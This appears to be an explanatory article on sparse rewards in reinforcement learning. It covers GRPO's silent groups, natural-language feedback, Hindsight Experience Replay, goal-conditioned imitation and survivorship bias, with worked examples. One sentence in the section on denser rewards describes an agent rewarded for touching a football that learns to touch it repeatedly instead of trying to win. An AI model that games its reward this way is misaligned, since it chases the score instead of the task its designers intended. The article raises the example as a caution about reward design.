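# Learning from natural-language feedback and hindsight relabelling in reinforcement learning agents

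## Why one number per attempt teaches slowly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent tries a task, receives a score (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to make higher scores more likely. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs and robots, and more recently to train large language models (LLMs) to solve mathematics problems, write code and operate software.

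In many of these tasks, the agent gets a score only at the end, and the score shows only success or failure, so an agent that fails has little to learn from. Two families of methods are meant to help the agent learn more from the same attempt. Hindsight relabelling keeps the record of the attempt but replaces the goal with one that the agent did reach. Learning from language feedback adds a critique, meaning words about the attempt that may point out what was wrong or how to fix it. The critique comes from a feedback provider, which can be a person, a model or a program.

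### The parts of the problem

Suppose an agent in a small simulated building with three rooms in a row is told to fetch the red key from the first room. It walks past the red key, picks up a blue key in the third room and carries that back to the entrance, so it receives a reward of 0.

The *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, what it holds and where the keys are. An *action* is one thing the agent can do in that state, such as stepping forward or picking something up. The *policy* is the rule that selects an action in each state, usually by giving every possible action a probability. When the agent is a language model, the model is the policy and its actions are pieces of text. A *trajectory*, or *rollout*, is the record of what the agent saw, what it did and what followed in one whole attempt.

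*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as finding a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. Two quantities help the agent find one. The *value function* gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onward under its current policy. The *advantage* of an action is the expected total reward after taking it, minus the value of the state. Suppose the agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts from the first room, but half the time once it has the red key. Picking up the key then has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.001 = 0.499. The agent could use this number to identify which moment of the attempt mattered, but it has to estimate the number from rewards. If every reward so far has been 0, the estimate that fits the data is 0 everywhere.

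Methods also differ in which attempts they can learn from. An on-policy method updates the policy using trajectories that policy has just produced. An off-policy method can also learn from old stored attempts, attempts by a different agent, or attempts at a different goal. Hindsight relabelling does the last of these when it uses an attempt to fetch a red key to train the agent to fetch blue ones. How well off-policy learning works may depend on the kind of agent. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, reports that older game-playing agents learned from stored old attempts without much trouble, whereas LLM training can become unstable when the data come from a slightly outdated copy of the model. The post's explanation for this difference is speculative.

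### Sparse reward

A reward is sparse when it is zero for almost every state and action, so the agent gets a signal only when it reaches the goal. If one attempt in 1,000 brings back the red key, the other 999 all get the same score, whether the agent came within a step of the key or walked into a wall.

A success-or-failure reward carries at most one bit of information, and only when the two outcomes are equally likely. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the average falls to about 0.011 bits per attempt. Even at one bit per attempt, a whole training run supplies little information. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines calculated that one of its own runs, with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Supervised learning, where the model sees the right text and is corrected at every token (a word or part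 of a word), supplies roughly 1,000 times more information per token when attempts are thousands of tokens long.

Yet reinforcement learning on LLMs works, and often quickly. The same blog post describes models that go from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred to a few thousand training steps. The post's explanation is that the single bit measures success at the task, which is what the engineers want, while most of the information in ordinary text is about something else. This is a fair objection to simply counting bits. But it applies only if the model already succeeds at a reasonable rate before training starts, as the post acknowledges. One number per attempt is enough for a nearly competent agent, but an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is hard to train this way.

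An obvious remedy is a denser reward, which gives partial credit for each part of the task. *FOSSIL* (2025) tests this in BabyAI, a grid world where agents follow written instructions. Agents succeeded on 12.7% of tasks with no feedback, 13.7% with a success-or-failure score, and 69.5% with a score that also added points for each completed subgoal and subtracted a little for each failed action. These agents learned by imitation, with the scores as an extra input, so the results apply to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

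Someone has to design denser rewards for each task, and a careless design changes what the agent learns. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing to win.

### What GRPO does with a group of failures

Much current training of LLMs uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Many earlier methods trained a second model, the critic, to estimate the value function. GRPO does without one, and as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, it takes its baseline from the scores of a group of attempts at the same prompt. The advantage of attempt i is

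Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

where rᵢ is the reward of that attempt and r̄ is the mean reward of the group. Training then makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If the agent tries the key task eight times and succeeds once, the mean reward is 0.125. Subtracting the mean gives the success an advantage of 0.875 and each failure an advantage of −0.125. Every action within an attempt receives the same advantage, so if the successful attempt included a pointless walk to the third room, the walk also gets 0.875. If all eight attempts fail, the mean and every advantage are 0, so the policy does not change.

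Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open LLM, omits the division because its reward is noisy. With the division, a lone success in a group of 16 would get an advantage of 3.75 whether it beat the failures by 1.0 or by only 0.1. With or without the division, a group of equal scores provides no learning signal.

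Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group silent if its attempts all succeed or all fail. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the group has G attempts, the chance of a silent group is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For the key task, with p = 0.001 and groups of 16, that chance is 98.4%, so about one group in 63 changes the policy. A group would need 693 attempts to have an even chance of containing at least one success.

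Silent groups are common on ordinary problems too. Bay and Yearick used the known solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups would be silent at the usual size of eight. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four while training a model on school mathematics. In 69% of the groups all the scores were equal, and in 55% every attempt had failed. Training raised accuracy on the test problems only from 25.5% to 28.4%, compared with 81.7% when the groups had eight attempts.

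*DAPO* (2025) describes a system that discards silent groups, where every attempt gets the same result, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with mixed results. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this throws out the hardest problems, because every attempt at them tends to fail, and proposes making more attempts at them instead.

Nie and colleagues tried a simpler method that gives each success a score of +1 and each failure −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. It reached 73.8% accuracy with groups of four, compared with 28.4% for their GRPO baseline, and 85.8% with groups of eight, compared with 81.7%. A group of failures therefore contains some useful information, but not much. A score of −1 makes the actions in a failed attempt less likely without indicating which other actions to try. For the agent with the blue key, it would penalize walking through the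 first room, which was correct, as much as ignoring the red key there.

### What feedback can carry

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of feedback on a multi-step task, ordered from least to most informative. The examples below show each kind for the key task.

| Feedback | Example | What the agent still has to find out |
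|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | Which step was wrong, and what to do instead |
| Place of the first error | "Your first mistake was in the first room." | The right action there, and any later steps it has wrong |
| Correction of the first error | "In the first room, pick up the red key." | Any later steps it has wrong |
| Demonstration | The full list of correct moves | Nothing, for this task |

Xu and colleagues prove that, in their model, the problem gets easier with each row of the table. A real critique can fit more than one row. "You passed the red key in the first room" identifies where the error occurred, and an agent that understands the sentence can also work out the correction.

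*LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023), a set of test tasks for agents that learn from language, sorts feedback by whether it rates the current performance, explains what was wrong with past behaviour or suggests what to do next. A single critique can do all three, but a reward can only rate performance, and the agent must often work out from that rating what the task is.

A demonstration would be ideal if it took no effort, but it requires someone who can already do the task and has time to show it. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for critiques as a middle course, since they give more information than a score and take less effort to produce than a full solution. They also point out that critiques already exist in large numbers, because users complain about chatbot answers and programs print error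 messages when code fails. However, the feedback provider is often absent when the agent goes into use, so an agent that has only learned to follow critiques may do no better on its first try.

### Two responses to the blue key

The first response is to relabel the attempt. The trajectory stays the same, but its instruction becomes "fetch the blue key", so the reward is 1. Of the 999 failures in 1,000 attempts, each one that ended with the blue key at the entrance becomes a success at fetching it. To learn from these relabelled attempts, the agent needs a goal-conditioned policy, which takes both the current state and the desired goal as inputs, so that one policy can serve for red and blue keys. Hindsight Experience Replay is the classic method of this kind.

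Relabelling needs no further attempts and no teacher, only a way to recognise what the agent achieved. The relabelled attempt counts as a complete success, so it teaches the agent how to cross rooms, pick things up and return, but it teaches nothing directly about the red key. This can help with the red key if the two tasks share enough of the skill, which is more plausible for two keys in one building than for two unrelated tasks.

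The second response keeps the goal and adds a critique in words, such as "you passed the red key in the first room", which bears on the task the agent failed. But GRPO's update takes only numbers, so the critique needs some other way to affect the agent's behaviour. A designer can put it in the prompt for the next attempt, turn it into a reward, or train the model on the better attempt that it makes possible. The agent also has to understand the critique, which Cheng and colleagues give as the main reason the approach received little attention before LLMs. The feedback provider can be wrong too, and if the key was in the second room, the critique would send the agent to the wrong place.

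### Regret, sample efficiency and generalisation

Researchers judge these methods by several measures, which are easy to confuse. Regret is the reward lost over a run of rounds compared with choosing the best response every time. If the best response earns b and the agent's expected rewards over n rounds are r₁ to rₙ, then

Regret(n) = (b − r₁) + (b − r₂) + … + (b − rₙ).

Suppose the reward on the key task also depends on the route, so that bringing the red key by the shortest route earns 1 and bringing it by a long detour earns 0.6. In round one the agent brings the blue key and earns 0. In round two it brings the red key by the detour, and in round three by the shortest route. Its regret is 1 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.4. Another agent that fails twice and then takes the shortest route has a regret of 2, although both finish equally skilled.

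Theorists try to prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, if regret equals the square root of the number of rounds, it is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average regret per round drops from 0.1 to 0.01. Regret is meaningful even if the agent never sees the reward. In the setting of Xu and colleagues, the agent sees only the feedback, and the researchers use the hidden reward to measure how well it did.

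Sample efficiency is how much performance a method gains per attempt. Unlike regret, it does not penalize a method for failing badly along the way, as long as the method learns quickly. The measurement depends on what counts as an attempt. An agent that tries the task, receives a critique and tries again has used two trajectories and one critique, so counting this as a single attempt overstates the method's sample efficiency.

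Generalisation is performance on goals, instructions, tasks or environments that were not in the training data. An agent that has memorised "the red key is in the first room" adds no more regret in this building but may fail in the next one. The wording of a critique can affect generalisation, since "look at the floor of each room before you leave it" would also help in other buildings, while "you passed the red key in the first room" helps in only one.

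## Hindsight Experience Replay: learning from the goal that was reached

Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) stores every attempt with its original goal, along with extra copies labelled with goals the agent reached along the way. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for simulated robot arms rewarded only for success. HER is still the usual way to relabel failures when a program can check the goal, such as the position of a box.

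### One value function for all goals

An ordinary value function takes only the state as input, so it covers a single task. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) proposed one neural network, V(s, g), that also takes the goal g as input, so what it learns about one goal can carry over to similar ones.

HER uses a version that also takes the action. Q(s, a, g) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s while pursuing goal g. Training moves this estimate towards a target,

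y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g),

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Deep Q-networks (DQN) learn this way and suit tasks with a short list of possible actions. For a robot arm, whose movements are continuous, Andrychowicz and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), which train a second network to propose the action instead of searching for the maximum.

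### The algorithm step by step

The designer must supply an off-policy learning algorithm, a reward function r(s, a, g) that can score any step against any goal, and a mapping m from each state to a goal which that state satisfies. For the key task, m could return the colour of the key at the entrance. For a robot pushing a box, it returns the box's position. Training then repeats five steps.

1. Pick a starting state and a goal g, and let the agent make one attempt, with some randomness in its actions.
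2. Compute the reward of each step under g. Store the state, action, reward, next state and goal in the replay buffer, a large memory of past steps.
3. Choose one or more substitute goals g′. The simplest version uses m(s_T), the goal that the last state of the attempt satisfies.
4. Recompute the reward of each step under g′, and store another copy of the step with g′ in place of g.
5. Draw random batches of steps from the buffer and update the networks.

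The state, action and next state are the same in every copy. This is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. For example, pushing a box left moves it left whatever the agent was trying to achieve.

The learner must be off-policy because the agent chose its actions while pursuing g, and would usually have chosen others while pursuing g′. An on-policy method would wrongly treat the stored actions as a sample of what its policy does for g′. The target y avoids this problem because it uses the observed result of action a, regardless of which goal the agent was pursuing, and then the network's estimate of the value of the best next action for g′.

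Step 4 also requires a reward function for every goal, because an environment that scores only the assigned goal cannot score a different one. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) lists two further assumptions in standard HER: each goal has a success-or-failure reward, and each state achieves exactly one goal, which a known function can identify. Both hold when the goal is a position for a box, but they are harder to meet for a goal like "wash up the dishes", which many different states satisfy.

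### Three bits by hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the method with a row of n bits. The goal is a target pattern, and the agent flips one bit per step in an attempt that lasts n steps. After each step, it gets a reward of 0 if the row matches the target and −1 if it doesn't.

An agent starts with three bits set to 000, and its goal is 110. It flips the first bit, then the third, then the first again, ending at 001. The table shows the score for the state after each flip, first with the original goal of 110 and then with 001 as the goal.

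| Step | Before | Bit flipped | After | Reward for goal 110 | Reward for goal 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | First | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 100 | Third | 101 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 101 | First | 001 | −1 | 0 |

If the buffer contains only −1 rewards, the value estimates for all actions settle at −1/(1 − 0.98) = −50, where 0.98 is the discount factor Andrychowicz and colleagues used. The agent then has no basis for choosing one bit flip over another.

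In the relabelled copy, the rewards are no longer all the same. In state 101 with goal 001, only the first bit differs from the goal, and flipping it earned 0. After many such examples, the network can learn to flip whichever bit differs from the goal. That rule also works for the goal 110, which this attempt never reached.

The relabelled attempt is still an indirect way to reach 001, since flipping the third bit would have been enough. An agent that copied the attempt would also copy the unnecessary flips. Q-learning can drop them once the network gives the direct flip a higher value.

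Each extra bit doubles the number of patterns. With 13 bits there are 8,192 patterns and an attempt reaches at most 13 of them, so an untrained agent hits the target at most once in about 630 attempts. With 50 bits, it hits the target at most once in about 22 trillion attempts. DQN alone solved the task with up to 13 bits, and adding HER raised that to 50. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that a bonus for visiting new states would not have helped DQN, because there are too many states to visit. The task suits HER unusually well, though, because one simple rule covers every goal.

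### Pushing, sliding and lifting

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm, with its fingers locked, moves a box to a target on a table. In the sliding task, it hits a puck so that it stops at a target beyond the arm's reach. In the pick-and-place task, it lifts a box to a point in the air. In every task, the goal is a position for the object, and the reward is −1 for each step in which the object is not within a small tolerance of that position. An attempt succeeds if the object ends within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding.

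A full training run consisted of 160,000 one-second attempts (200 epochs of 800), or about 44 hours of simulated arm movement. The simulator completed this in 2.5 hours for pushing and pick-and-place and 6 hours for sliding. HER is more sample-efficient than its baseline, but it still needs far more attempts than most people would want to run on a physical arm.

Andrychowicz and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds. DDPG without relabelling solved none of the three tasks. With an added bonus for rarely visited states, it made some progress on sliding and none on the others. DDPG with HER solved all three almost perfectly, although sliding required the right choice of substitute goals. To help with pick-and-place, the researchers started half of the training attempts from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. They later found this unnecessary if some of the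 targets were on the table.

### Which goals to substitute

They compared four ways of choosing the substitutes. In three of them a number k sets how many substitute goals each step gets.

| Strategy | Source of the substitute goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final | The last state of the attempt | Solves pushing and pick-and-place, but not sliding |
| Future | k random states from later in the same attempt | Best overall with k = 4 or 8, and the only one to solve sliding |
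| Episode | k random states from anywhere in the same attempt | Solves pushing and pick-and-place, but not sliding |
| Random | k random states from all of training so far | The only one to fall short on pushing and pick-and-place |

The "future" strategy probably works well because a step may have helped bring about the states that came after it. In the three-bit example, "future" can give step 2 either 101 or 001 as its goal. The "episode" strategy could also give it 100, the state the agent was leaving at that step.

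Performance drops when k goes above 8, because too few steps with real goals remain in the buffer. Relabelled steps make up 80% of the buffer with k = 4, about 89% with k = 8, and about 94% with k = 16.

The best choice of goals for relabelling depends on the task. Matthews and colleagues tuned HER on a simple version of Craftax, a game that generates a new world for each attempt. Their best setting relabelled each attempt with one goal the agent had achieved and one random goal, which it usually had not achieved. Negative examples apparently helped on this task.

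### Shaped rewards, a single goal and a physical arm

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried several dense, shaped rewards based on the distance between the object and its target. Neither DDPG nor DDPG with HER solved any of the tasks with these rewards. They suggest that the agent was optimising distance, while success depended only on whether the object ended within a fixed radius of the target. Another possible reason they give is that a distance reward penalises pushes in the wrong direction, and some of their agents learned not to touch the box at all. The partial credit in *FOSSIL* worked much better, so the failure applies to these simple formulas and not to dense rewards in general.

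*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) also tested whether HER helps when only one goal matters. With the same target in every attempt, DDPG with HER still did much better than DDPG alone. It learned more slowly than when the targets varied, so the paper recommends training on many goals even if only one is of interest. One objection to this advice, in the reviews published by NIPS (now NeurIPS), is that the two experiments measured success on different goals, and the single target may just have been a hard one.

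Finally, the researchers tried the pick-and-place policy on a physical arm. A camera system estimated the position of the box, the policy ran in the simulator from that starting point, and the physical arm copied the simulated joint angles. The policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after retraining with random noise of about 1 cm in the observations. Five trials are very few, and the test mainly measures the simulator's accuracy and the policy's tolerance of small errors, so it adds little to the case for relabelling.

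### An implicit curriculum and its limit

Early in training, a nearly random policy may nudge the box a few centimetres, so the substitute goals are a few centimetres away. As the policy improves, it moves the box further and the substitute goals become harder. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because nobody plans the order. Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez (2021) add in *Hindsight Task Relabelling* that the substitute goals become increasingly likely to lie near the true goals.

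This progress depends on the agent reaching new places, and HER gives it no direct reason to look for them. If the arm never touches the box, the substitute goal is where the box already was. Every step then earns 0 whatever the arm did, and the agent learns nothing about pushing from the relabelled attempt. This was unlikely in the 2017 pushing set-up because the gripper started directly above the middle of the 30 cm square in which the box was randomly placed. But an agent that never leaves the first room of our building will only collect goals from that room.

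Liu, Trott and colleagues (2019), in *Competitive Experience Replay*, tested this limit by adding to HER an exploration contest between two agents learning the same task. The main agent loses a point when it visits a state that its rival also visited, and the rival gains one. In two mazes where a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target, HER with the contest had the highest final success rate. On 12 further robot tasks, the contest improved on HER alone wherever HER was not already near its maximum performance, so relabelling by itself had evidently left some exploration undone.

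Craftax is a harder test, since its full version has 512 goals, from collecting one piece of wood to standing next to the final enemy. Matthews and colleagues found that HER improved their baseline only marginally there. Their own method, LEO, extends relabelling to every goal. Its network outputs a value for each goal at once, so every step in the game updates all 512 values. This is only 34% slower than training on one goal, and 264 times faster than making 512 relabelled copies of each step.

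LEO did much better than HER on the full game, and better still when used to teach an ordinary goal-conditioned network. But even an agent that learns about every goal from every step gets little help with goals its attempts never come near. After a billion steps, one of these teacher-and-student agents got one level down into the dungeon in 20% of attempts and two levels down in 0%, to the nearest percent.

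### How often the method applies

One NIPS reviewer liked the idea but worried that it would rarely apply without a lot of insight into the task. The reviewer wrote that a designer teaching a robot to kick a ball into a goal would probably need substitute goals for reaching the ball, touching it and aiming it. The designer could also use these subgoals to build a shaped reward, so the experiments might show the value of good subgoals rather than of relabelling.

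The researchers replied that HER had beaten the shaped rewards they tried. The reviewer was not satisfied, because none of these rewards used potential-based shaping, which adds a reward for progress without changing which policy is best. One came close by rewarding the reduction in distance at each step, but it replaced the success reward instead of adding to it. The paper therefore lacks the comparison the reviewer wanted.

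The worry seems about half right. HER needs only the mapping m, not a list of subgoals, but choosing m takes knowledge of the task. Andrychowicz and colleagues defined goals by the position of the box. Had they used the position of the arm, the agent would have learned to position the arm accurately instead of moving the box. The right choice is obvious for moving objects and navigating mazes, and most of the evidence for HER comes from tasks like these.

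In *VADAR*, Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested HER on a simulated multi-stage kitchen task. After they had trained the agent by imitation, HER barely changed its success rate. Two variants that gave HER information about the subgoals did no better. HER was a baseline for their own method, and they report this test on a single task, so the result is only a reason for caution about HER.

HER also requires the agent to know its goal. Packer and colleagues studied agents that must infer the task from experience. They had to design a new relabelling scheme because an agent can't infer one common task from a batch in which each attempt has its own substitute task.

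Another reviewer expected HER to work best with continuous goals such as positions, where knowing how to reach one point helps with reaching nearby points, and less well with a list of separate goals, where learning one helps less with the others. The marginal gain on Craftax's 512 goals fits this expectation, but HER helped more on the simpler version of the game, which also has a list of separate goals, 136 in total.

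### What later methods add

Much recent work keeps the relabelling and changes the rest of the method. *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) applies relabelling to agents that learn options, which are reusable skills that a higher-level policy combines. Two option-learning methods averaged between 11% and 14% success without relabelling. With HER, or an extension called 2HER, average success approached 100% on some tasks, and the best version averaged 69% across all environments.

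Other papers refine the choice of data. *ACDC* (2026) scores stored attempts by diversity and quality, and weights the two according to the agent's current success rate. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) compares three definitions of the substitute goal. One is close to the original definition and uses states, while the other two use the goal's logical structure.

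Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, argue that relabelling alone leaves much of the data unused. Their method adds two terms to the training objective. One encourages the policy to repeat an action that led to a goal it later reached. The other draws several goals from a past attempt, checks what a slightly older copy of the policy would do for each of them, and pulls the policy for the real goal towards the average of those actions:

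prior(a | s, g) = average over g′ of π′(a | s, g′),

where π′ is the older copy and g′ is a goal from the attempt. The reasoning is that if the agent can get from g′ to g, then a good action for reaching g′ is a sensible one to try for g. The method can therefore suggest actions for a goal that the agent has never reached from that state.

The table gives mean success rates over five seeds on two tasks with the robot arm and one with a simulated hand. GCHR builds on SAC (soft actor-critic), another off-policy algorithm.

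| Method | Pick-and-place | Pushing | Hand reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 3.8% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| DDPG with HER | 15.3% | 10.2% | 23.4% |
| SAC with HER | 10.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| GCHR | 35.4% | 60.5% | 75.5% |

These gains are large, but HER's 10.2% on pushing is far below its nearly perfect result from 2017. The likely reason is shorter training, since an epoch was 2,000 steps for Lei and colleagues and 40,000 in the 2017 experiments. If so, the table shows that GCHR learns faster, but not that HER would have stayed at 10% with longer training.

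The theory behind GCHR also assumes that all states that satisfy a goal are about equally good starting points for the next goal. This is plausible for a box on an open table, but it fails in one of the kitchen tasks of Saxena and colleagues. Agents trained only on the current subgoal put a kettle on a tray without leaving room for a mug, and the mug then knocked the kettle off the counter.

Lei and colleagues also added random noise to the arm's actions in the pushing task. GCHR was the most robust to this noise, while methods that only imitate relabelled attempts were very sensitive to it, possibly because they treat a lucky outcome as if the actions had reliably caused it.

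## Goal-conditioned imitation: when a lucky outcome is mistaken for skill

Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) relabels attempts as HER does, but it drops the value function and trains the policy to copy the relabelled attempts. This works well if an action always has the same result. If results depend partly on chance, the agent also copies actions that reached the goal by luck. HER's value function becomes inaccurate for a related reason.

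### Copying every attempt

*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta et al., 2019) introduces GCSL, a method that repeats three steps. It is based on the observation that every attempt is a successful demonstration of how to reach the state where it ended.

1. Pick a goal and let the current policy make an attempt at it.
2. Pair each state in the attempt with every later state. If the later state came h steps afterwards, record the agent's action in the earlier state as the right one for reaching the later state in h steps.
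3. Train the policy on all the examples so far, so that the recorded actions become more likely.

An attempt with 50 steps gives 1,225 examples. The real aim is to maximise J(π), the probability that an attempt under policy π ends at the goal g, averaged over goals. GCSL instead maximises the likelihood of the recorded actions. If it relabels only with the final state s_T, its objective is

J_GCSL(π) = average over attempts of Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g = s_T, h = T − t),

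where T is the length of the attempt. Since J counts only the final state, detours cost nothing, though Ghosh and colleagues report that their agents learned fairly direct routes in practice.

"Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning" compared GCSL with HER and with PPO, a standard on-policy method that does no relabelling, on five simulated tasks. GCSL did much better than both at pushing a block and turning a valve with a robotic claw, and slightly better at landing a spacecraft. PPO was slightly ahead at opening a door. GCSL was also less sensitive than HER to network size and update frequency. It learned much more slowly when all its data came from random actions, so it benefits from collecting new attempts as the policy improves.

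### What the proofs require

Ghosh and colleagues prove that

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C,

where α is the largest difference in action probabilities between the new policy and the one that collected the data, and C does not depend on the new policy. Raising J_GCSL therefore raises a lower bound on the success rate, provided the policy changes little. The bound is loose, however. For attempts of 50 steps, as in their experiments, a change of just 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.98, although J can never exceed 1.

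Their second theorem is more informative but needs two conditions. The environment must be deterministic, so that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and the data-collecting policy must give every action a nonzero probability. If the trained policy's action probabilities are then within ε of GCSL's ideal solution everywhere, its success rate is less than εT below the best possible. With ε = 0.001 and T = 50 steps, the gap is at most 5 percentage points. In the proof, the two policies act side by side. They choose different actions with probability at most ε at each step, and as long as their actions match, a deterministic environment takes them through the same states.

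The theorem does not give the number of attempts the agent needs to reach a given ε. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) point out in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that the theorem also relies on the worst error in any state, while data can only be used to estimate the average error.

### Throwing the key or carrying it

Suppose an agent is holding the red key and its goal is to get the key to the entrance. Throwing it there works 20% of the time. Carrying it works 50% of the time and fails when the agent drops it. In 1,000 stored attempts, the agent threw the key 900 times and carried it 100 times, so 180 throws and 50 carries got the key to the entrance.

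GCSL learns how to reach the entrance only from the 230 attempts that ended there, and 78% of them are throws. Bayes' rule gives the same result for any action a, state s and goal g:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

where β(a | s) is how often the data contain the action and P(g | s, a) is how often the action leads to the goal. For throwing, this is 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.23 = 0.78. The new policy succeeds 0.78 × 0.2 + 0.22 × 0.5 = 27% of the time, whereas always carrying the key would succeed 50% of the time.

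More data of the same kind would not help, because 78% is the correct share of throws among the successes. The agent needs to know which action succeeds most often, but GCSL estimates how common each action was among the successes. This difference is harmless in a deterministic environment. An action that cannot lead to the goal never appears among the successes there, so the agent copies only actions that work.

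The new policy still succeeds more often than the attempts in the old data, which succeeded 23% of the time. If the agent keeps collecting new attempts at this one goal and retraining only on those, the odds of carrying rise 2.5-fold each round, and after five rounds it succeeds 47% of the time.

With several goals, however, repeating relabelled imitation can make the agent perform worse. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) split each round into two steps. The first averages the agent's behaviour over all the goals it was pursuing, and the second shifts this average towards actions that reach the goal in question. The second step always improves performance, but the first can reduce it by a larger amount.

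Suppose the agent has already learned to carry the key whenever the goal is the entrance. Its second goal is to get the key onto a high shelf by the entrance, which it can only do by throwing. It makes 100 attempts at each goal. Of the 100 carries, 50 reach the entrance. Of the 100 throws, 20 land in the entrance instead of on the shelf, and GCSL relabels them as good examples of reaching the entrance. Throws now make up 20 of the 70 examples for that goal. The agent imitates these examples, so it throws 29% of the time when the goal is the entrance, and its success rate there falls from 50% to 41%. If the agent repeats this with fresh data, the rate falls to 37%, then 35%, and approaches 30%.

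Eysenbach and colleagues prove that such declines can happen, and in their small example a single round reduces the reward by 13%. They expect the problem when goals require different actions in the same states. If the goals require similar actions, averaging can help by reducing noise. They also propose a modified method that guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

### Value learning overrates luck too

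HER can also mistake luck for skill, even though it estimates how well each action works. Relabelling is usually justified on the grounds that the goal does not affect how the environment responds. This holds for a goal chosen in advance, but HER chooses its substitute goals after the outcome. It can record a throw that lands in the entrance as a success for that goal, but when a throw lands elsewhere, it substitutes another goal and records no failure for the entrance.

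Suppose the agent has thrown the key 100 times at the entrance and 1,000 times at the shelf, and 20% of the throws in each group landed in the entrance.

| Records with the entrance as the goal | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Throws at the entrance | 20 | 80 |
| Relabelled throws at the shelf | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 220 | 80 |

The estimated success rate for throwing is 220/300, or 73%, although the true rate is 20%. Throwing now looks better than carrying, whose estimate stays at the correct 50% because the agent never carries the key when aiming for the shelf. If the agent had also carried the key 100 times for the entrance and 1,000 times for other goals, relabelling would have raised that estimate to 550/600, or 92%, which is still higher than the estimate for throwing. The bias therefore reverses the ranking only if the worse action is relatively more common in attempts at other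 goals.

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this survivorship bias. They demonstrate it with a simulated robot that can take either a short path, where it has a 75% chance of being stopped, or a longer, safe one. HER learned to take the short path, and ordinary Q-learning the safe one.

### Repairs

One remedy is to add goals chosen without regard to the outcome. If the agent relabelled all 1,000 shelf throws with the entrance as their goal, including the 800 that missed it, the estimate would be 220/1,100, or the correct 20%. But when there are many possible goals, an attempt rarely reaches one picked at random, so this brings back the sparse-reward problem that HER was meant to solve. Keeping more attempts at the original goal reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 throws at the entrance instead of 100, the estimate would be 400/1,200, or 33%.

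USHER combines random goals with hindsight goals and gives each record a weight. Leaving out its dependence on the number of steps remaining, the weight is

W = P(g | s, a) / (u · P(g | s, a) + (1 − u) · P(g | s′)),

where u is the share of goals chosen without regard to the outcome. P(g | s, a) is the probability that hindsight relabelling will pick goal g after action a in state s, and P(g | s′) is the same probability once the next state s′ is known. A neural network learns to estimate both.

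In the table, 100 of the 300 records have a goal chosen in advance, so u = 1/3. Each success gets a weight of 3/11 and each failure a weight of 3. The weighted totals are 60 successes and 240 failures, which gives the correct success rate of 20%. The data must include random goals because hindsight records contain no failures, and reweighting cannot add any.

Schramm and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is correct in the long run if the state contains everything that affects what happens next. They also compare USHER with HER on several tasks.

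| Task | HER | USHER |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car at a traffic light | Runs the red light | Waits for green |
| Simulated robot throwing a ball, with a 50% chance of wind | 55% success | 75% success |
| Simulated wheeled robot with a path that may be blocked | About 50% success | Nearly 100% success |
| The same task on a physical robot | 4 of 10 goals | 6 of 10 goals |

USHER also matched HER on deterministic robot-arm tasks, so the correction did not slow learning where it was unnecessary. The test on the physical robot is too small to show much. In the ball-throwing task, the wind stayed the same throughout each attempt and the agent could not observe it. This breaks the assumption behind the proof, but USHER still did better.

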